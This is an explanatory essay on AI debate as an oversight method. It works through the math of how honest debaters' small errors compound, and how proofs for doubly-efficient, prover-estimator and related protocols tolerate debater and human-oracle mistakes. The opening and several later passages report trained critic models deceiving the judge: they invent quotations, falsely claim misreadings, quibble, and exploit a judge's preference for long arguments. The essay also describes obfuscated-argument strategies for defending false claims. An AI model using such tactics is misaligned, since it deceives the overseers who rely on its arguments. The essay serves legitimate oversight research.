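The critic's behaviour shows how training strengthens the dishonest side. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end, it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It had learned to point out skipped steps and quibble over ambiguous wording. Proposers with the right answer therefore benefited less often from a concession.

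The first trials set no limit on the critic's length. The critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The model could already solve nearly two thirds of the problems when training began, so many of those wins must have come against correct solutions. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they also make it harder for an honest critic to explain a subtle error, and so may cause some honest critics to lose.

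Weakening the judge, by preventing it from reasoning at length, led to bolder dishonesty. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Giving the proposer an extra turn to reply did help here. The judge's verdicts were more reliable, and the proposer was nearly as accurate as it was with the stronger judge and no reply. However, the replies were still poor examples of honest debate, because proposers resorted to capital letters and accusations.

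Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report win rates by role without separating honest from dishonest wins. The judge's overall reliability stayed stable, but that figure combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions, so we can't tell from the study how often an honest debater lost at each stage of training.

A similar experiment earlier in 2026 went less well. Its proposer became more accurate, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became easier to exploit during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of the problems, and the experimenters had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, also report misaligned incentives after training agents to play prover–estimator debate, a more formal version of the game.

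It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Another 2026 experiment replaced training with best-of-N sampling, which takes less compute, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters on programming, puzzle and formal proof tasks. Selecting better speeches for the proposer alone worked about as well as selecting them for both sides. In the Google DeepMind trials, however, a critic that didn't learn alongside the proposer was no better than having no critic. The difference may arise because best-of-N can only choose among speeches the model already produces, which may not optimize the proposer enough to expose a fixed critic's weaknesses.

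Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also tested separately whether a critic could learn to recognise correct solutions and whether it could learn to convince the judge. They kept the proposer's solutions fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. When they rewarded the critic for saying whether a solution was right, it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whether by supporting the solution or refuting it, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. In either case, a debater that can recognise the right answer may still lose while defending it, and making the debater more capable won't necessarily prevent those losses.

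## What an honest mistake does to protocols with formal guarantees

Completeness and soundness guarantees assume that the honest debater carries out its strategy correctly. If it sometimes makes mistakes, how much the guarantees weaken depends mainly on how many steps the strategy has and whether one wrong step is enough to lose.

### How small errors compound

Suppose the defender of a correct claim has to complete *d* steps, gets each one wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and loses if any step is wrong. The defender completes them all with probability $(1-e)^d$, so

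$$\text{completeness error} = 1-(1-e)^d$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the defender loses about 10% of ten-step debates. With an error rate of 8%, it loses about 57%. When the error rate *e* is small, the chance of losing a debate with *d* steps is close to *d* times *e*, so a debater needs about a tenth of the error rate to do equally well in a debate with ten times as many steps.

Debate experiments don't supply a value for *e* because they measured whole debates rather than individual steps. In about 7% of their debates, honest human debaters lost and poorly used evidence was tagged as a cause. That figure already covers every speech they made, so using it as *e* would count the same mistakes several times. If an honest debater failed in 8% of three-round debates, the formula would give an error of about 2.7% per round.

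The formula can also be too pessimistic. Mistakes may cluster in debates that the debater finds hard throughout. If they all fell in the same 8% of debates, the loss rate would stay at 8% however many steps there were. Opponents also miss some mistakes. If an opponent exploited only a quarter of them, an 8% error rate per step would be equivalent to a 2% rate, and the defender would lose 18% of ten-step debates instead of 57%. But a guarantee against every possible opponent has to cover one that exploits every mistake.

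### Doubly-efficient debate

In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider arguments that people could check in full, but only at great expense, such as the case for every clause of a long contract. Prover A defends a claim, prover B disputes it, and the verifier can put questions to an oracle, which stands for human judgement. In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and the debate has three steps:

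1. A writes out the whole argument, which is *T* steps long.
2. B names one step that it claims is wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step, which takes at most one question to the oracle.

Every step passes if A's argument is correct. Otherwise at least one step fails, and B can find it by working through the argument, so the honest prover always wins. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because honest provers do little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

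The compounding formula applies here with *d* equal to *T*. One slip anywhere in A's argument gives B a wrong step to name, even if A's conclusion is right. With an error rate of 1% per step, A would complete a thousand-step argument without a slip about once in 23,000 attempts. An honest B is less likely to lose because of a slip, since it can recheck the one step it plans to name, while A would have to recheck all thousand.

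In another version, A states only what the computation looks like halfway through, B says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on the chosen half until one step remains. A thousand-step computation takes about ten rounds. If an honest B picks the wrong half, it can't recover, because everything A defends from then on may be true. If an honest A gives a wrong midpoint, it has to defend a falsehood for the rest of the debate. The ten-step figures therefore apply to both provers: an honest prover loses about 10% of debates at an error rate of 1% per round, and about 57% at 8%. Keeping the rate as low as 1% may be difficult, since an early move in this version depends on hundreds of underlying steps.

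The main theorem allows for people giving different answers to the same question. At each step, A states how likely people are to say yes, and the two provers jointly draw a random number that decides which answer to carry forward. In the paper's example, A reviews studies on caffeine and learning and estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in one of them. If B objects, the verifier collects many human judgements. A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise B wins. If B never objects, the result of A's procedure stands. The verifier accepts a correct claim with probability at least 3/5 and an incorrect one with probability at most 2/5.

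This proof does allow for one kind of honest error. A estimates each probability from a sample, and some samples will be unrepresentative. A therefore takes enough samples to keep the chance of a bad estimate below 1/(50*T*) at each step. The chance of avoiding bad estimates throughout is then at least

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{50T}\right)^T \ge 98\%$$

This is the compounding formula with an error rate that shrinks as the argument gets longer. For a thousand steps, the error rate has to be below 1 in 50,000. Larger samples can bring it that low because sampling errors average out, but they don't help a prover that misunderstands the question, because it will make the same mistake in every sample.

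The final answer also mustn't be too sensitive to small shifts in human judgement. Let *K* be the largest factor by which such a shift can be magnified in the final answer. The number of judgements the verifier needs to settle an objection grows with the square of *K*. Even when *K* is 1, the constants in the proof put that number at about 20 million, so the theorem shows how the requirement grows but doesn't give a practical number of judgements to collect.

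Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that provers can predict human judgement very accurately on any question. They leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough, and whether debate can work if the oracle itself gives wrong answers to some questions.

### When no careful strategy would help

If A has to write out the full argument, the debaters can't go straight to the disputed point. In recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent picks one to attack, and they repeat this until a person can judge the remaining subclaim. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest debaters can defeat this procedure with obfuscated arguments.

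Suppose both debaters know that a huge number is the product of two primes, but neither can factor it. The dishonest debater claims the number has no prime factors, because there are none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false, but reliably picking a false one would amount to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt this example would make a real debate fail, because the judge could see that factoring is unusually hard, but they also give a more general recipe for such arguments.

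To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement P that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both P and "P implies F". If P is false, the first assertion is wrong, and if P is true, the second is. The debater can then split both assertions in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 assertions, and exactly one is false. An honest opponent who can only guess which of two assertions to attack in each round will reach the false one in one debate out of 1,024.

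The compounding formula gives the same result when *e* is one half, but the honest debater hasn't made a mistake at any step. More care or rechecking would reduce random slips but wouldn't help here. To find the flaw, a debater needs more knowledge or much more computing power.

The honest debater can still say there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. Any step the judge checks will be right in the correct argument and almost always right in the obfuscated one. A judge who trusts such arguments will therefore accept false claims. Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, said she had always thought of obfuscation as "a completeness problem". A judge can protect soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then honest debaters who need long, delicate arguments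 will lose.

Barnes and Christiano found these arguments in debates between people about physics problems. For comparison, they also drafted honest arguments, two of which had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable.

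It isn't always clear whether an honest debater lost to obfuscation or argued badly. According to the notes on one honest argument, it would probably lose if the judge examined a particular step, because its writer hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations were available. Barnes later said the honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The researchers also hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so some of the flaws may have been possible to find.

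### Probabilities instead of yes or no

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent an easier task. The opponent, now called the estimator, doesn't have to find the false subclaim. A round goes as follows:

1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true, taking the earlier ones into account.
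3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim in the next round.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. The prover earns points in proportion to the size of the error if it correctly said which way the estimate was wrong, and loses points in the same proportion if it named the wrong direction. In earlier rounds, the score depends on how the estimate for a claim compares with what the estimator's next set of estimates implies about it. The points at stake grow by a fixed factor each round, so a late success outweighs all earlier losses.

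Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator rates each as 90% likely to be true. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, on which the estimator is off by only 10 points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the estimator will be off by about 1 point. The honest estimator no longer loses for failing to find the flaw, because the prover can't find it either.

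For any strategy the prover might use, the theorem guarantees that some estimator with comparable computing power can keep a lying prover's average reward close to zero. But the proof builds this estimator with a procedure that nobody could run in practice, because it requires the correct answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

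The guarantee allows an honest estimator to be wrong about every subclaim, as long as the prover can't tell whether each estimate is too high or too low. If the prover can recognise a mistake, such as an estimate of 60% for a subclaim that both would normally rate at 90%, the estimator loses points according to the size of the mistake. In doubly-efficient debate, a debater who names the wrong step loses the whole debate.

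When a commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't, Irving answered that the method requires the two to have similar knowledge and ability. A much stronger prover could make arguments that an honest estimator couldn't counter.

An honest prover has less room for error than an honest estimator. The completeness guarantee requires a single strategy that answers every subclaim correctly on all but a small share of questions. The prover can therefore fail completely on a few questions, but can't make a few errors on each. If each question involved 100 subclaims and the prover had an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, it would answer all of them correctly on only about 37% of questions, and the theorem requires more than 50%. Most debates wouldn't need a condition this strict, because an error on a subclaim that the debate never reaches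 might do no harm.

The payoffs also leave little room for mistakes. If the estimator is honest too, a truthful prover earns only about 1/*n* per debate on a question *n* bits long, which is 0.001 when *n* is 1,000. If the prover calls an estimate too high in the last round when it is 10 points too low, it loses 0.1, so one such mistake in a hundred debates cancels everything it earned by telling the truth. The prover can avoid this risk by always calling estimates about right, but then nothing deters the estimator from lying.

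Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the prover will usually answer correctly once neither side can gain much by changing its strategy, but the proof depends on strict conditions. Guaranteeing correct answers to more than 80% of questions when *n* is 1,000 requires an honest strategy that fails on at most about 1 question in 80,000.

### Which small errors stability absorbs

The completeness guarantee also requires stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims make only a small difference to the main claim. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be two sets of probabilities for the subclaims, and let $P(p)$ and $P(q)$ be the probabilities they imply for the main claim. An argument is $(\epsilon, \rho)$-stable if

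$$|p_i-q_i|<\epsilon \text{ for every } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad |P(p)-P(q)|<\rho\,\epsilon$$

The main theorem sets $\rho$ to one half, so errors must at least halve at each level on the way up. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, an estimator who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with about 95%.

An argument can have this property if it has more support than it needs. Suppose three independent subclaims are all true, and any two are enough to prove the main claim. If the estimator rates each at 90%, the main claim comes out at about 97%. If one of the three is false, the argument needs both of the others, and lowering their estimates from 90% to 80% lowers the main claim by about 17 points.

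An argument that needs every subclaim is far less stable. If the estimator rates each of ten subclaims at 90%, the main claim comes out at only 35%. A dishonest estimator could exploit this by rating a true main claim at 35% in one round and all ten subclaims at 90% in the next. The two sets of estimates are consistent, and the prover can't point to any subclaim on which the estimator is more than 10 points off. Stability prevents the estimator from splitting a large lie into small ones like this.

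Stability therefore protects an honest prover against small errors spread across many estimates. It doesn't protect a prover who mistakenly asserts a false subclaim, because that error is larger than a few points.

Honest estimators don't need stability to beat lying provers, so without it the protocol is less useful but not less safe. Barnes called the definition of stability "pretty strong" because it excludes any proof that needs every step to be correct. She also doubted that the protocol solves her original examples of obfuscated arguments.

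Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an unstable argument can be made stable if each human judgement it relies on has enough independent evidence behind it. The protocol then takes a majority vote over the pieces of evidence, but it can't check that they are independent. If three studies share the same faulty data, all three votes may be wrong, and the protocol may accept a false conclusion. The protocol therefore needs independent evidence for safety as well as stability.

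### An attempt to train the protocol

Guan and Hou trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human oracle. After each batch of debates, the researchers trained the estimator to match the oracle's verdicts, and after every fifth batch they trained the prover to earn more reward.

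Neither model clearly improved. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou connect the failure to four assumptions in the theory.

| Assumption | What Guan and Hou measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are accurate | Gap between its estimates and the oracle's verdicts | Large swings and no consistent improvement |
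| The prover's arguments are stable | Whether subclaims stay relevant to the claim they support | Subclaims drifted off the point |
| Each side responds well to the other | The prover's reward and how far it moved from the original model | Reward near zero or negative, with almost no change in the model |
| The oracle is reliable | Whether repeated oracle calls agree | Noisy rewards, weakly related to correctness |

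Guan and Hou say these failures are structural, not caused by the experiment's small scale, but they list small models and short debates among its limitations. They don't claim to have refuted the theory. Because the prover hardly learned anything, the experiment can't show how a capable prover would exploit an honest estimator's mistakes. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, and a subclaim can be relevant without the argument being stable.

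The results show that these models fell far short of the honest participants in the proofs. In one printed debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with what they were supposed to support. The estimator stayed close to 50% on every claim, even though it had access to the passage.

### When the human oracle is wrong

An honest debater can also play perfectly and still lose because the person who answers the last question gets it wrong. In a post for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Irving distinguishes random human errors from systematic ones. Asking more people averages out random errors but not systematic ones, so when errors are systematic, the debate has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

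A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post described how a systematic bias could defeat an honest estimator. If people tend to rate claims as improbable when they sound negative, the prover can word its subclaims so that people's judgments contradict one another. The estimator then loses points either for disagreeing with people or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem for the method.

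His post suggests assuming that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, say 1%, though we don't know which ones. The debater who disputes the claim may then overwrite the human answers to up to 1% of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover can win only with an argument that would survive any such set of errors.

But the 1% has to be a share of some particular set of questions. Trained debaters may ask people very unusual questions, and nearly all of these could fall within the 1% that people get wrong. In another commenter's example, the question is whether a certain program ever stops running. The opponent could overwrite every answer relevant to that program while staying far below 1% of all questions about programs. The rule therefore makes correct claims harder to defend, and it doesn't help a prover who fails to find a robust enough argument.

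Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a similar assumption to remove the opponent. They object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. In their protocols, a single prover convinces the verifier if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong.

In one version, the prover commits to a full list of questions and answers and proves that they lead to the claimed result. The verifier then checks a random selection of the answers with the oracle. If the result holds even when 1% of the answers are wrong, a dishonest prover has to falsify more than 1% of them to change it. The chance that 300 random checks miss every false answer is then less than 5%. The compounding formula now favours the verifier, because a dishonest prover has to pass every check.

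The same checks also catch honest mistakes. If an honest prover independently records 0.1% of its answers wrongly, at least one of the 300 checks will fail about 26% of the time. The verifier will then reject a correct result, even though errors would have to be ten times as common to affect it. Doubly-efficient debate would be even stricter, because a list of 10,000 answers would contain about ten mistakes and the opponent would need to point out only one.

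A computation is fragile if its result depends on every one of many oracle answers being right. Without an opponent, the verifier has to check all of those answers, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover protocol can work for every fragile computation. Doubly-efficient debate can handle some of them because an honest opponent finds the one wrong answer, provided the opponent doesn't make a mistake.

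### Protecting the transcript

Drucker uses "stability" in a different sense in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, where the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen symbols of a debate. In an ordinary debate, changing one symbol might turn a losing transcript into a winning one, and this verifier would almost certainly miss the change. Drucker calls a debate stable if the honest debater disputing a false claim can always force a transcript that differs in a substantial share of its symbols from every transcript the verifier would accept.

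To achieve this, the debaters write their messages in an error-resilient code designed for conversations over a noisy line. The code spreads each message over many symbols, so each side can still work out what the other meant if noise changes some of them. The version Drucker uses can correct errors in nearly a quarter of the symbols. If the dishonest debater has lost, small changes to the transcript don't change the decoded debate, so that debater still loses. Turning the loss into a win would require changing many symbols, and a few random checks would then have a good chance of detecting the changes.

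A debater might ignore the code, so Drucker adds a short side debate about whether the debaters have followed it. The encoding adds much less length than an earlier method, in which debaters repeated all previous moves on every turn.

If an honest debater chooses the wrong move, error-resilient encoding preserves it as faithfully as it would the right one, so the encoding doesn't correct bad arguments. Drucker also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and the stability property applies only when the claim is false.

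### Errors by debaters and errors by the oracle

The table lists the errors that each result allows without losing its guarantee.

| Result | Errors by an honest debater | Errors by the human oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed human answers | None | None |
| Doubly-efficient debate, varying human answers | Bad samples, with a probability below 1/(50*T*) per step | Random disagreement, but not systematic error |
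| Prover-estimator debate | Complete failure by the prover on a small share of questions; errors by the estimator that the prover can't detect | Random errors, if there is enough independent evidence to vote on |
| Irving's overwriting rule | None | Any errors, up to a fixed share of questions |
| Chen and colleagues' robust computations | None | Any errors, up to a fixed share of answers |
| Drucker's stable debates | Corrupted symbols when the claim is false, but not wrong moves | No human oracle |

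None of these results covers an honest debater who makes outright mistakes with a fixed probability at every step. The doubly-efficient theorem for varying human answers does have some slack, because it accepts correct claims with probability 3/5 and the definition of completeness requires only more than 1/2. If the honest prover also failed outright in a share *δ* of debates, the verifier would still accept correct claims more than half the time as long as

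$$(1-\delta)\times\frac{3}{5} > \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta < \frac{1}{6}$$

A failure limit of one in six allows an error rate of about 1.8% per step over ten steps, but only 0.018% over a thousand, according to the compounding formula. Honest human debaters used evidence poorly and lost in 7% of debates, which would be within that limit. But those debates lasted about three rounds on average, and the debaters had no prescribed strategy to depart from.
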